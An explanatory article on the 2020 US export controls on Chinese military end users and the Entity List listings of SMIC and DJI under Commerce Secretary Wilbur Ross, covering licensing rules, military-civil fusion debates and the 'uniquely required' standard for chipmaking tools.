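# Wilbur Ross and the 2020 US export controls on Chinese military end users, SMIC and DJI

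## Ross's role, export licensing and military-civil fusion

In 2020 the US Commerce Department, under Secretary Wilbur Ross, tightened its controls on exports to China several times. In April it widened the licence requirement for goods going to Chinese military uses and military buyers. In December it added the chipmaker SMIC and the drone maker DJI to the Entity List, which names organisations and people subject to extra export licence requirements. For decades American policy had been to sell China civilian technology and withhold anything that would strengthen its armed forces. That policy depended on telling civilian sales from military ones, and by 2020 officials in Washington thought this was getting harder.

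### What Ross controlled

Ross, a private-equity investor, was Commerce Secretary from February 2017 to January 2021. His department includes the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces US controls on exports with both civilian and military uses. The bureau's rulebook, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), sets out which goods, software and technology need a licence, and for which destinations, uses and users. The old export control statute expired in August 2001, and successive presidents kept the controls in force by executive order until Congress passed a replacement, the Export Control Reform Act, in 2018. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2020) relied on that act when it issued the April rule.

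Ross had wide powers over individual licence applications, though other departments could contest his decisions. President Clinton (1995), in *Administration of Export Controls*, left final decisions with the Commerce Secretary but let the Departments of State, Defense and Energy review any application. A reviewing department has 30 days to recommend approval or refusal, and is treated as having no objection if it doesn't respond. If the departments disagree, the case can go through two committees of officials to the Export Administration Review Board. The Commerce Secretary chairs the board, which decides by majority vote, and a department that loses the vote can appeal to the President.

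Ross had less control over the Entity List. The End-User Review Committee decides who goes on it. Commerce chairs the committee, which also includes State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2020), which published the SMIC and DJI listings, states that the committee adds an entry by majority vote but removes or modifies one only by unanimous vote. Ross's department therefore could not list a company on its own vote, or remove one if any other member objected.

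Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, the committee's rules of procedure, any member department can propose a listing, and a department that disagrees with the vote can appeal through the same levels to Ross's review board and then to the President. A listed company can request removal in writing but has no administrative appeal if the request is denied.

### How an exporter finds out whether a sale needs a licence

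A licence is the government's permission for a particular export. Most American exports do not need one. The exporter must work out whether a given sale does, based on what the item is, where it is going, who the buyer is and what the buyer will do with it.

The first answer is an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), the code that places an item on the US control list. In 3A991, which covers many ordinary electronic components, the 3 stands for electronics and the A for equipment and parts. Other letters in that position include B for machinery used to make or test things, D for software, and E for technology, meaning know-how. The last three digits identify the entry, and numbers in the 990s generally mark less sensitive goods. Products that fall under the regulations but have no specific entry are classified as EAR99.

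Once exporters have the code, they look up the destination in a chart that lists the reasons for control that apply to each country, such as national security or regional stability. The regulations also apply to goods after the first sale. A resale from a third country to China can need a licence, and so can a transfer between two companies inside China.

Many products need no licence based on the item and destination alone, but the end use or end user can change that. A component that can ship to a Chinese toy factory without a licence may need one if it is going into a missile, and any item subject to the regulations may need one if the buyer is on the Entity List.

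An exporter that needs a licence can sometimes use a licence exception, which lets it ship without applying if the sale meets stated conditions. One covers certain shipments for the US government's own use. The Bureau of Industry and Security allows almost no exceptions for companies on the Entity List, so the seller has to apply.

How officials treat an application depends on the licensing policy attached to the control. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse the license unless the applicant can persuade them otherwise. Case-by-case review presumes neither approval nor denial. The difference matters a good deal for SMIC, but the older controls on China had already shown that case-by-case review is not necessarily lenient.

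### The rules for China before 2020

In June 2007 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to require licences for some goods that otherwise needed none, when the exporter knew they were going to a military end use in China. The bureau's *Revisions and Clarification of Export and Reexport Controls* (2007) defined military end use as building an item into military goods, or using it to operate, maintain, develop or produce them. Exporters had opposed the draft in 57 comments totalling more than a thousand pages. The bureau cut the list from 47 classification numbers to 31 full or partial ones, and removed the codes for common encryption products altogether. The remaining list covered about twenty kinds of product, including aircraft engines, lasers and inertial navigation systems. The bureau estimated that the control would require new licences for only about $5 million worth of goods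 a year.

Officials had to review applications case by case and refuse any export that would make a "material contribution" to China's military capabilities and advance its military activities against US security interests. In 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security put the number of applications under these controls at two or three a year for China, Russia and Venezuela combined. It believed that few exporters applied because they expected a refusal.

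The 2007 control covered military end uses but not military end users. Some exporters had asked for a published list of Chinese military buyers so that they would not have to identify them themselves. The Bureau of Industry and Security refused because the control depended on how a buyer would use an item, "not necessarily by whom it will be used". In principle, an American firm could sell a listed laser to a Chinese army hospital without a licence, provided it had no reason to think the laser would end up in a weapon or in work on one. Other controls partly filled this gap. An older rule on general-purpose microprocessors already covered military users as well as military uses, and the Entity List could be used to restrict sales to a named buyer.

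After Russia's occupation of Crimea, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Russian Sanctions* (2014) extended the military end-use control to Russia and added a control on military end users. It defined these as the armed services, the national guard and national police, intelligence organisations, and any other person or company whose work is meant to serve military end uses. In November the Bureau of Industry and Security (2014) applied both controls to Venezuela, after the Venezuelan military's violent crackdown on protesters. China stayed under the end-use control alone until 2020, so a listed product sold to Russia's national police needed a licence because of the buyer, while the same product sold to China's police did not.

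BIS chose this lighter treatment because it was trying to widen civilian trade while narrowing military trade. The 2007 rule also created a category of "validated end-users", Chinese companies with a record of purely civilian business that could receive approved items without individual licences. This approach assumed that civilian and military buyers were reasonably distinct.

### Military-civil fusion and how far it goes

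Military-civil fusion (*junmin ronghe*) is China's policy of sharing technology, firms and research between its civilian economy and its armed forces. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) traces the policy to 1978, when Deng Xiaoping introduced "civil-military integration", largely to get state arms makers producing civilian and dual-use goods. Hu Jintao introduced the term "military-civil fusion" in 2007. Under Xi Jinping, the policy became a way for the military to draw on civilian technology and for civilian firms to compete for defence contracts that had long gone only to state conglomerates.

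The Chinese texts are broad statements of ambition, and neither of the two from the October 2017 Communist Party congress orders companies to do anything. Xi's report to the congress promised deeper reform of defence science and industry and called on the country to "build integrated national strategies and strategic capabilities". The congress also wrote military-civil fusion into the party's constitution as the last of seven strategies, after others such as sustainable development and revitalising the countryside.

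Senior American officials nonetheless described military-civil fusion as a legal obligation for companies. Vice President Mike Pence said that companies in China "must share their technologies with the Chinese military", and Secretary of State Mike Pompeo said in January 2020 that they had to do so "under penalty of law". BIS used milder language in the preamble to its April 2020 rule, citing China's "widespread civil-military integration" as a reason for exporters to examine their customers more closely.

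The best-known rebuttal is *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), by Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They found no statute that makes participation compulsory. China's legislature had put a fusion law on its agenda in 2012 and was still working on a draft in 2020. Other laws impose vague duties, such as the 2015 National Security Law, which obliges citizens and enterprises to safeguard national security. Kania and Laskai accepted that the party-state can force a company to hand something over without any law, but argued that such coercion had not produced fusion. They cited Chinese experts' estimate that only 2 percent of private high-tech firms did defence work in 2019, mostly in auxiliary roles, up from less than 1 percent in 2010. In their view, Chinese leaders kept pressing the policy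 because it was going slowly.

Military-civil fusion is still important. In *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion*, testimony to a congressional commission, Kania (2023) called it a "consequential component" of Beijing's strategy to catch up with the United States. Major Jonathon Lee (2025) goes further in *The Role of Military-Civil Fusion in PLA Strategy*, crediting it with speeding up the modernization of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces.

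Procurement records give more direct evidence, at least for AI. McFaul and colleagues collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024, and looked closely at the 338 organisations that had won at least two. Nearly three-quarters of these were companies that reported no state ownership, but eleven of the fifteen biggest winners were state firms or defence-linked institutes. The data exclude classified contracts and rely on what companies disclose about their owners, and the researchers could not tell whether fusion policy had caused the pattern.

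These figures are consistent with the 2 percent estimate. Private firms can make up most of the military's repeat suppliers in a field even if very few of all private firms supply it. Neither number supports Pence and Pompeo's account, in which every Chinese company is already an arm of the military.

Beijing now says little about "military-civil fusion". According to *The Staged Death of China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2026), Beijing dropped the phrase because it had become an irritant in relations with Washington, but continued the strategy. McFaul and colleagues also noticed the silence but thought the reasons were unclear.

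### Why this troubles a licensing system

Exporters usually know their customers but often know little about their customers' customers. Companies that sold through distributors complained about the draft of the 2007 rule because they could not tell where a part would go after resale, especially once someone had built it into another product. The Bureau of Industry and Security answered that exporters already had to screen their sales, and that "knowledge" under the regulations includes having reason to know. That answer is fair when the warning signs are visible. It helps less when a commercial firm with a real civilian business also takes defence contracts, as fusion policy is meant to encourage.

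A control on users avoids part of the problem, since the exporter no longer has to trace each component. But it is blunt, because once a company counts as a military end user, its purchases of listed items for civilian products need licences too. How blunt it is depends on how far military-civil fusion extends, which is disputed. If nearly every Chinese firm serves the military, the category no longer distinguishes between firms, and if only a few do, the task is to find them. Kania and Laskai thought many were fairly easy to find, because they advertised their military ties. McFaul and colleagues are less optimistic. The vast majority of the private vendors and research institutions in their data were under no US sanctions, and they expect this mixed supplier base to complicate export licensing.

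### SMIC, DJI and the machinery of chipmaking

DJI makes small camera drones for hobbyists, film crews, surveyors and police forces. Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest contract chipmaker, manufactures chips that other companies design. Export controls based on end use are hard to apply to SMIC because the same machine in its factory can make chips for phones or radars, depending on who placed the order.

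The committee's licensing terms for SMIC depended on how advanced the chips were. The industry calls each generation of chipmaking a process node and labels it in nanometres, such as 10 or 7. A smaller number means a more advanced generation, with more transistors in the same area, though the number is no longer the actual size of anything on the chip.

A factory builds a chip in layers on a disc of silicon. For each layer, a lithography machine projects a pattern of light onto a light-sensitive coating, and other machines then etch material away or deposit more. Light of a shorter wavelength prints finer patterns. The older deep ultraviolet machines use wavelengths down to 193 nanometres, while extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sold in 2020, use 13.5 nanometres. A chipmaker without EUV can pattern the same layer several times to print finer features than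 one deep ultraviolet exposure allows, but this takes longer and makes defects more likely.

The committee set a presumption of denial for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nanometres and below, including EUV technology, and case-by-case review for anything else SMIC might want to buy. Besides lithography machines, chip plants use etching, deposition and inspection tools, many of which can work at several nodes.

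## The April 2020 military end-use and end-user rule

In April 2020 BIS extended its control on military buyers, which had applied to Russia since 2014, to China. Ross announced the change and two related measures in a Department of Commerce release. He cited the risks of trading with countries that have "histories of diverting goods" bought from American firms to military uses, and said certain entities in China, Russia and Venezuela had tried to get around American export controls. The release contained no example of a diverted shipment.

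BIS published the rule on 28 April, and it took effect on 29 June. The 2018 export control act let BIS skip the usual draft and comment period, so exporters could not contest the wording in advance as they had in 2007.

The rule covers open military purchases as well as the deception Ross described, in which a buyer orders goods for a civilian purpose and then passes them to the armed forces. A Chinese shipyard that openly orders parts for a destroyer is covered, and so is a front company. But the rule is much narrower than Ross's warning about whole countries. It applies only to a set list of items, and only when the exporter knows or has reason to know that the use or the buyer is military.

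### What BIS changed

For China, the biggest change was the new control on military end users. The Bureau of Industry and Security kept the definition it already used for Russia and Venezuela. The last part of that definition covers anyone whose work is meant to serve military end uses, so the control applies to private companies as well as the armed forces and police. A listed laser for a Chinese army hospital needed no licence under the 2007 rule but now needed one.

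BIS also widened the definition of military end use. The definition still covered building an item into a military product, meaning one that appears on the US Munitions List, the government's list of weapons and other defence articles, or under certain codes that Commerce uses for military goods. It had also covered items for the "use", development or production of such products. The regulations define "use" as operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing, so under the old wording an exporter could have argued that a workshop that only repaired equipment fell short of "use". BIS now listed the six activities separately so that any one of them would be enough, and extended the definition to any item that "supports or contributes to" one of these activities, or to development or production.

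BIS added seventeen classification numbers to the list of covered items and broadened some existing entries. The most important addition was probably 3A991, the code for ordinary electronic components, which BIS included without any technical limit. BIS also added equipment for making and testing electronic parts (3B991 and 3B992), some light-sensitive coatings used in lithography, and related software. It restored the common encryption products it had dropped from the 2007 list, under 5A992 and 5D992. Other additions ranged from underwater acoustic equipment to magnetometers, but the list still excluded EAR99 goods.

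Applications now faced a presumption of denial instead of case-by-case review. BIS said this was consistent with its older rule on microprocessors for military users, which already had the same presumption. The presumption also applied to more sensitive items outside the list that already needed a licence for some other reason, if they were going to a Chinese military user. The only remaining licence exception was for certain US government shipments.

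The last change expanded filing requirements. Previously, exporters did not have to file electronic shipping information for many shipments worth less than $2,500 unless the goods needed a licence. For shipments to China, Russia and Venezuela, BIS now required a filing for anything on the control list, whatever its value, with narrow exemptions such as personal baggage. Exporters also had to enter the correct classification number even when no licence was needed. This gave BIS a record of small civilian sales that it previously could not see in detail.

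### One component, before and after

An exporter needs a licence if, at the time of export, it has "knowledge" that a listed item is intended, "entirely or in part", for a military end use or a military end user. Knowledge includes having reason to know, so an exporter cannot protect itself by not asking. The requirement applies even if the item's purpose is mostly civilian, as long as it is partly military.

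Suppose an American company sells 10,000 signal amplifiers, classified under 3A991, to a Chinese electronics firm. The firm makes car radios but also has a small workshop that repairs radar for the Chinese navy.

Before 29 June 2020, the American company needed no licence under the military end-use control. The code 3A991 was not on the covered list, so the sale was free even if the seller knew that some of the amplifiers would end up in the radar. China was also not yet subject to the control on military end users. (Had the parts been microprocessors, the separate rule on those might have applied.)

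After that date, the answer depends on where the parts are going and what else the customer does. If the firm wants 200 of the amplifiers for its workshop, the sale involves a military end use, assuming the radar counts as a military item on the American lists. Putting a part into the radar is incorporation, and using one to fix the radar also contributes to its repair. The seller cannot treat the order as civilian even though the other 9,800 amplifiers are for car radios.

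Even if all 10,000 are for car radios, and so have no military end use, the sale probably still needs a licence because the firm itself looks like a military end user. Its repair of naval radar is intended to support a military end use, and BIS set no minimum share of a company's business that such work must make up to count. On a plain reading, even if the repair workshop brings in only 1 percent of the firm's revenue, licence applications for parts used in the rest of the business face a presumption of denial.

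The American company therefore has to find out what its customer plans to do with the amplifiers, whether any part of the customer's business does defence work, what equipment that work involves, and whether the equipment is military under American law. If the customer is a distributor, the same questions apply to the next buyer. A page on the customer's website advertising naval contracts would give the seller reason to know about its defence work. If the seller applies for a licence, it must include everything it knows about the military uses and users.

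### The companion measures

On the same day, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) abolished a licence exception known as CIV, which had let exporters send certain items controlled for national security reasons to most civil end users in countries of concern without first applying for a licence. In *Elimination of License Exception Civil End Users (CIV)* (2020), BIS acknowledged that many countries integrate civilian and defence technology for ordinary economic reasons, but argued that this integration could support military modernization and made it harder for companies to identify the real users. BIS said it had relied on export data from existing CIV users, published national strategies, and unnamed enforcement cases in which supposedly civilian buyers had diverted American goods.

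BIS expected the change to cause exporters only limited extra work on physical shipments, since a licence typically lasts four years and can cover planned sales. BIS had no data to estimate the effect on technology sent electronically.

The third measure was only a proposal. BIS wanted to remove the parts of another exception that let companies in partner countries re-export items controlled for national security reasons to countries of concern without an American licence. According to JD Supra's *New Controls Target Tech Exports*, one of Commerce's concerns was that the United States and its partners saw the threats significantly differently. Ending those provisions would have returned the decision on such sales to the US government.

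### Who should do the checking

BIS and the exporters agreed that civilian and military customers in China were becoming harder to tell apart. BIS responded in two different ways on the same day. It ended the CIV exception, which took the judgement away from exporters and required a licence for every affected sale. Under the military end-user rule, it left the judgement with exporters and called for "increased diligence" in checking Chinese customers. This spares civilian trade from licensing, but it relies on companies to make a distinction that BIS itself considered difficult.

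Exporters evidently found the definition of a military end user unclear. The law firm Kelley Drye's *Commerce Announces New Military End User List* described "significant due diligence burdens" for companies that had to identify military end users on their own. In December, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of 'Military End User' (MEU) List to the Export Administration Regulations* (2020) reported more than 80 requests for guidance on the April rule. Some asked whether particular organisations, 34 in all, were military end users.

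BIS argued that the government needed to see sensitive transactions before they happened so that it could refuse them or attach conditions. It did not expect many applications. It expected the wider rule to bring in more than the two or three a year it had been receiving, but thought the likelihood of denial would keep the increase within its existing paperwork estimate.

That estimate was a very loose upper limit, since it allowed for roughly 45,000 submissions of all kinds (31,878 hours at 42.5 minutes each). By late December, less than six months after the rule took effect, exporters had filed "several hundred" applications under it, well within the official forecast. Even so, the prospect of denial had clearly not deterred companies as it had before. Some may have applied because they were unsure whether they needed a licence, as suppliers to SMIC seem to have been.

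### The letter to SMIC's suppliers

Earlier in 2020, some suppliers asked Commerce for military end-user licences to sell to SMIC. The department told them they did not need any, according to three people Reuters interviewed for *U.S. Tightens Exports to China's Chipmaker SMIC, Citing Risk of Military Use* (2020). BIS changed its position on 25 September. Caixin's *U.S. Imposes Restrictions on Exports to China's Top Chipmaker* (2020) reported on a letter, seen by Bloomberg, in which the bureau wrote that SMIC and its subsidiaries posed "an unacceptable risk of diversion to a military end use". American firms would now need licences to send the company certain products.

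The letter was based on a separate power in section 744.21, which contains the military end-use rule. Under paragraph (b), BIS can tell an exporter that specific exports need a licence because of an unacceptable risk of military use or diversion. It can notify one company privately or everyone through the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration must give or direct any individual notice, and must follow an oral notice with a written one within two working days.

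This power is wider than the ordinary rule because it can cover any item, even one not on the covered list, and because it depends on the government's assessment of risk rather than the exporter's knowledge. BIS therefore only had to judge that the risk was unacceptable. It did not have to establish that SMIC was a military end user or that anyone had diverted a machine from one of its factories, or publish its evidence. SMIC said it had received no official notice and denied any military ties, according to the South China Morning Post's *US tightens exports to China's biggest chip maker SMIC*.

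The practical effect was uncertain at first because outsiders did not know which suppliers had received the letter. NDTV's *US Tightens Exports to China's Chipmaker Citing Risk of Military Use* named Lam Research, KLA and Applied Materials, three American makers of chipmaking equipment, as companies that might now need licences. It described the step as less severe than blacklisting, which the Pentagon was already discussing with other agencies. A supplier without a letter could in principle keep shipping, unless it had its own reason to think its goods were for military use.

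### The list of military end users

Once the control covered end users as well as end uses, BIS's 2007 reason for refusing to publish a list of Chinese military buyers no longer applied. Exporters asked for names again, and on 23 December 2020 BIS published the Military End-User List, with 57 Chinese and 45 Russian entries. Two days earlier, Ross had said the list would "assist exporters in screening their customers" in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Department Will Publish the First Military End User List* (2020), which counted 58 Chinese entries.

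The list names about seventy Chinese organisations, more than the official count, because BIS grouped together eight subsidiaries of the state aircraft-engine maker AECC and did the same with seven subsidiaries of the aviation group AVIC. Most are in aviation or aerospace. A few are less obvious, such as the National Satellite Meteorological Bureau and Hong Kong's Government Flying Service. An earlier draft had 89 Chinese and 28 Russian names, according to The Standard's *China's aviation and defense firm AVIC sanctioned along with 58 others* (2020). SMIC was not on the published list because the government had put it on the Entity List a few days before.

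BIS issued the list under the same power to inform exporters that it had used for the SMIC letter, but this time it informed all of them at once. Its private letters and licence refusals had left other companies unaware of what it had decided about a buyer. Every organisation on the list already met the definition of a military end user, so the list did not widen the rule. Exporters still had to do most of the checking themselves, because BIS warned that the list was incomplete and that exports to an unlisted buyer could still need a licence. The law firm Wiley told clients in an alert, *Commerce Creates Military End User List Restricting US Exports*, that they would still have to "grapple with" the definitions for buyers not on the list.

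### Section 744.21 since 2020

The Bureau of Industry and Security has since extended the rule to more countries. Its *Revision of Controls for Cambodia Under the Export Administration Regulations* (2021) added Cambodia in December 2021, when Burma was already covered. The bureau's current text, *Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'*, also includes Nicaragua. The rule is now far stricter for Russia and Belarus, where it applies to every item subject to the regulations, with a policy of denial for nearly all of them.

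For China, the rule is largely as Ross left it. The knowledge test, the words "entirely or in part", the presumption of denial and the definition of military end use have not changed. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has moved some military-intelligence bodies to a separate section and applied the rule to Chinese military end users outside China, but only if the list names them. In July 2024, BIS's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024) proposed changes to these controls and a new category of "military-support end user", which the current section does not contain.

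The Chinese part of the list has hardly changed either. In August 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 7 to Part 744* consisted almost entirely of names from December 2020. BIS had added one company, Beijing Skyrizon, in January 2021, and two of the original names were no longer listed. No Russian names remained, and the sections for the other countries were empty. Exporters therefore still have to identify most Chinese military end users themselves. They can also check the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. Morrison Foerster's *DoD Expands the Section 1260H Chinese Military Companies List* (2026) notes that BIS has suggested that a company's presence on an earlier version of that list is a warning sign that calls for further checks.

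In September 2025 BIS extended both the Entity List and the Military End-User List to any company at least 50 percent owned by listed organisations, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates* (2026). It suspended the change that November for a year, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension until 10 January 2027. During the suspension, a subsidiary that is not named on a list is not covered by its parent's listing, but an exporter must still check whether the subsidiary is itself a military end user.

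## The December 2020 listing of SMIC and DJI

The September letter restricted sales to SMIC only for the suppliers that received it. On 18 December 2020 BIS put SMIC on the Entity List, which extended the restriction to every exporter. The same rule added 76 other names, including DJI. BIS did not ask for public comment beforehand, and the rule took effect four days before it appeared in the Federal Register.

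The Bureau of Industry and Security added 25 institutes of China's state shipbuilding group to the list for acquiring, or trying to acquire, American goods for PLA programmes. It added five construction and shipbuilding companies over China's claims in the South China Sea. It also added five people whom American prosecutors had indicted in 2015 for stealing trade secrets, and several European firms that had supplied aircraft parts to the Iranian airline Mahan Air. To list any of them, the End-User Review Committee needed only "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that they had acted against American security or foreign policy interests or might well do so.

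### The terms for SMIC

BIS listed SMIC and ten related companies, citing China's military-civil fusion doctrine and evidence of dealings between SMIC and "entities of concern in the Chinese military industrial complex". BIS did not name those entities.

From then on, anyone selling SMIC an item subject to the EAR needed a licence, with no exceptions. This requirement was much broader than the April rule, which covered only a set list of products. The law firm Cooley explained to clients that it also covered some goods made abroad, such as those containing more than a minimum share of controlled American content.

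SMIC got more lenient licensing terms than most of the 77 entities added to the list. BIS set a presumption of denial only for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nanometres or below, and reviewed all other items case by case. For sixty of the 77, the presumption of denial covered every item.

BIS expected the whole rule to bring in about 150 extra licence applications.

### Ross's argument

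Ross made his case in a U.S. Department of Commerce release and in a television interview on the same day. He said the government would not let American technology "help build the military of an increasingly belligerent adversary", and called SMIC a perfect illustration of the risk. His argument has roughly this form:

1. SMIC has "relationships of concern" with China's military industry, and the state's fusion policy and subsidies tie it more closely to the government's aims.
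2. With American technology, SMIC could give China an advanced chipmaking capability of its own.
3. China would use that capability to support "destabilizing military activities".
4. The United States should therefore withhold the technology.

The release is about military modernization and does not mention AI.

If the premises are true, they justify withholding any tool that would help SMIC reach the advanced nodes, even if the tool has other uses. The rule was narrower than that, and Ross's spoken account of it was less precise than the text. According to Fox Business' *US to blacklist dozens of Chinese companies, Wilbur Ross says*, he said SMIC would be explicitly prohibited from acquiring technology to build chips with circuits of 10 nanometres and smaller. But the rule's presumption of denial covered only technology uniquely required for such chips, and an applicant can overcome that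 presumption, at least in principle.

In *U.S. blacklists dozens of Chinese firms including SMIC*, Alper, Shepardson and Pamuk (2020) more accurately reported Ross as saying that the government would "presumptively deny" licences for technology at those levels, but even they left out the word "uniquely", which was in his department's release.

### The evidence on SMIC's military ties

Ross's first premise was a factual claim, and the government published little to support it. A Commerce official told reporters on a call that the department had "hard evidence" that SMIC's clients were using its chips to support the Chinese military, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Adds 77 Entities to Entity List, Including China's SMIC*. The official added that months of talks with SMIC had not resolved the department's concerns.

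SOS International, a defence contractor in Virginia, published a study of SMIC in August 2020. A short summary by CIRA, the SOS International group that produced the study, describes various ties between SMIC and China's defence sector, including a continuing relationship with CETC, a state-owned developer of military electronics. The reported ties are a good reason to look harder at SMIC's customers, but they don't establish which chips CETC received or whether any went into weapons.

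The Pentagon made a stronger claim on 3 December, when it added SMIC, the oil company CNOOC and two others to its list of "Communist Chinese military companies". The list rests on Section 1237 of the 1999 defence authorisation act (Thompson Hine, 2020). *United States adds China's SMIC and CNOOC to Defense blacklist* (Alper and Pamuk, 2020) described the law as requiring a catalogue of companies "owned or controlled" by the PLA. A business relationship with CETC does not amount to PLA ownership or control. Unlike the Entity List, the designation did not restrict exports, but under an executive order from November 2020 it would stop Americans from buying SMIC's shares from late 2021.

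SMIC called assumptions about its military ties "untrue statements and false accusations" and said it did not manufacture for any military end user or end use, according to *U.S. blacklisting of SMIC to badly affect production capacity* (2020), a report by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN. In an earlier statement, SMIC had pointed out that BIS had granted it numerous export licences and, in and before 2016, validated end-user status, a category BIS created in 2007 for trusted civilian buyers. BIS had therefore once been satisfied with SMIC's business, but this is weak evidence about its customers in 2020.

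The two sides were partly talking about different things. SMIC was describing its customers and the purposes for which it sold its chips, while the Commerce official was describing what the customers did with them. A contract chipmaker can sell to a civilian design firm without knowing that the firm supplies a radar maker. But under BIS's broad definition, a design firm whose work is meant to support military end uses is itself a military end user, so one such client would make SMIC's denial wrong. Outsiders could not settle the question without the government's evidence.

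The remedy also did not match the evidence. The same Commerce officials said SMIC was mostly producing at older nodes and did not yet have the technology for 10 nanometres and below. If its clients were already putting its chips to military use, those chips must have come largely from the older production lines. Yet BIS chose case-by-case review for the tools on those lines and kept the presumption of denial for tools to make chips that SMIC could not yet mass-produce. Officials could still refuse a licence for an older line, but the stated policy did not require them to start from refusal.

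Wang Wenbin, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, accused the United States of oppressing foreign companies. China's commerce ministry said Washington had "once again wielded its state power to suppress Chinese companies" and promised to protect their interests, but did not say how. Neither ministry addressed the details of the listing.

### DJI

In the Fox Business interview, Ross said the newly added companies "are tied to the People's Liberation Army". This description fits the shipbuilding institutes and matches the government's allegation about SMIC, but BIS did not give such ties as the reason for listing DJI.

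BIS listed DJI alongside three other Chinese organisations, including the genetics company AGCU Scientech, for activities contrary to American foreign policy interests. In a single sentence covering all four, BIS said they had enabled "wide-scale human rights abuses within China", either by misusing people's genetic data or by high-tech surveillance, "and/or" had helped China export items that aid repressive governments. BIS did not specify which of these DJI had done. Surveillance is the natural reading for a maker of camera drones, and Cooley understood the entry that way. DroneXL's *DJI's response to being placed on the economic blacklist* (2020) cited a Bloomberg report that DJI had supplied police drones to the public security bureau of Xinjiang under a deal for "strategic cooperation". DJI had announced the deal on its website and later removed the statement.

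DJI's licence terms were stricter than SMIC's. BIS set a presumption of denial for everything subject to the regulations except items needed to detect, identify or treat infectious disease, which it would review case by case. An American company selling an ordinary electronic component to both firms would therefore have been more likely to get a licence for SMIC, the alleged military supplier, than for DJI.

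DJI first said it was disappointed and reminded American customers that they could still buy and use its drones, which was correct because the Entity List restricts what companies may send to DJI, not what DJI sells. On 22 December it added that it had "done nothing to justify being placed on the Entity List". DroneXL thought DJI could probably manage without American hardware. Some of its drones had used thermal cameras from FLIR and processors from Ambarella, but a recent model seemed to have a thermal camera DJI had developed itself. The effect on software was less clear, because DJI relied on Google's Android for one of its controllers and on American app stores to distribute its apps.

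The Pentagon made the military allegation later, when it put DJI on its own list of Chinese military companies in October 2022. DJI sued two years later and lost in 2025 (Fan, 2026, *DJI wins key procedural victory in lawsuit over inclusion on Pentagon backlist*). On 14 August 2026 a federal appeals court ordered the lower court to reconsider the case. The judges found "no publicly stated rationale" for the Pentagon's belief that DJI contributes to China's defence industry, and held that the lower court should not have relied on the unclassified record alone (Godoy and Freifeld, 2026, *Chinese drone maker DJI gets fresh chance to escape Pentagon’s blacklist*). DJI stays on the list during the review. The Defense Department may not contract with listed companies, and a broader ban on buying their products through third parties takes effect in 2027.

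### What "uniquely required" means

For SMIC, the effect of the listing depended almost entirely on the words "uniquely required", which BIS had not defined. Suppose SMIC wants to buy two machines from American companies: an inspection machine that works only on chips at 10 nanometres and below, and an etching machine that works equally well at 14 and 7 nanometres.

The rule is easy to apply to the inspection machine, which has no use outside the advanced nodes, so its maker faces a presumption of denial. The etching machine is a harder and more realistic case. Taiwan News reported that Handel Jones, who runs the research firm International Business Strategies, had told the Wall Street Journal that some tools for 14-nanometre chips could also produce 7-nanometre ones. SMIC was already making 14-nanometre chips and developing a more advanced process, so it could truthfully say it wanted the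 etching machine for its existing production and later use it for the next generation.

The law firm Orrick's *The New "Uniquely Required" Standard of U.S. Export Licensing Policy for SMIC* (2021) interprets the phrase by starting from the EAR's existing definition of "required" technology, which covers only the part "peculiarly responsible" for reaching a given level of performance. A car that can go 300 miles an hour needs tires and fuel, but only the engine is peculiarly responsible for the speed, so only the engine is "required", even though it can also run more slowly. An engine "uniquely required" for 300 miles an hour would have to run at that speed and no other, because otherwise the word "uniquely" would add nothing. On this reading, the etching machine escapes the presumption because it also works at 14 nanometres.

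BIS didn't settle the matter. Orrick reported that a senior official told industry representatives that a tool for nodes both above and below 10 nanometres would get case-by-case review. On another occasion the same official said that "uniquely required" meant items that could be used at 10 nanometres and below but also at larger nodes, which would put the etching machine under the presumption of denial. Orrick preferred the literal reading but warned that exporters could have little confidence in it, because officials were free to interpret their own policy and could refuse a shared tool even under case-by-case review.

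### The McCaul and Rubio letter

Michael McCaul, the senior Republican on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and Marco Rubio, a Republican on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, objected within three days. In a letter to Ross dated 21 December, which appears in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul and Rubio Call for Strengthening of Entity List Rules for SMIC* (2020), they called the terms "utterly ineffective" and suspected that BIS had listed SMIC "for show and parochial commercial interests".

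Their main evidence was a figure they attributed to public comments by TSMC, the industry-leading Taiwanese chipmaker. They wrote that nearly 95 percent of the tools SMIC needed for chips below 10 nanometres could be reused from older generations. If so, the presumption of denial would cover only about one tool in twenty. They did not cite a particular statement by TSMC, and a count of tools treats them all as equally important. A plant that has 95 percent of its equipment but lacks an essential machine may be unable to make the chip, or may have to use a slower and more expensive method.

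McCaul and Rubio asked for a threshold of 16 nanometres instead of 10, and for the words "capable of producing" instead of "uniquely required". The table applies the competing versions to four hypothetical tools.

| Where the tool works | "Uniquely required", read literally | The BIS official's second answer | McCaul and Rubio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only at 10 nm and below | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |
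| At both 14 and 7 nm | Case by case | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |
| Only at 14 nm | Case by case | Case by case | Presumption of denial |
| Only at 28 nm and above | Case by case | Case by case | Case by case |

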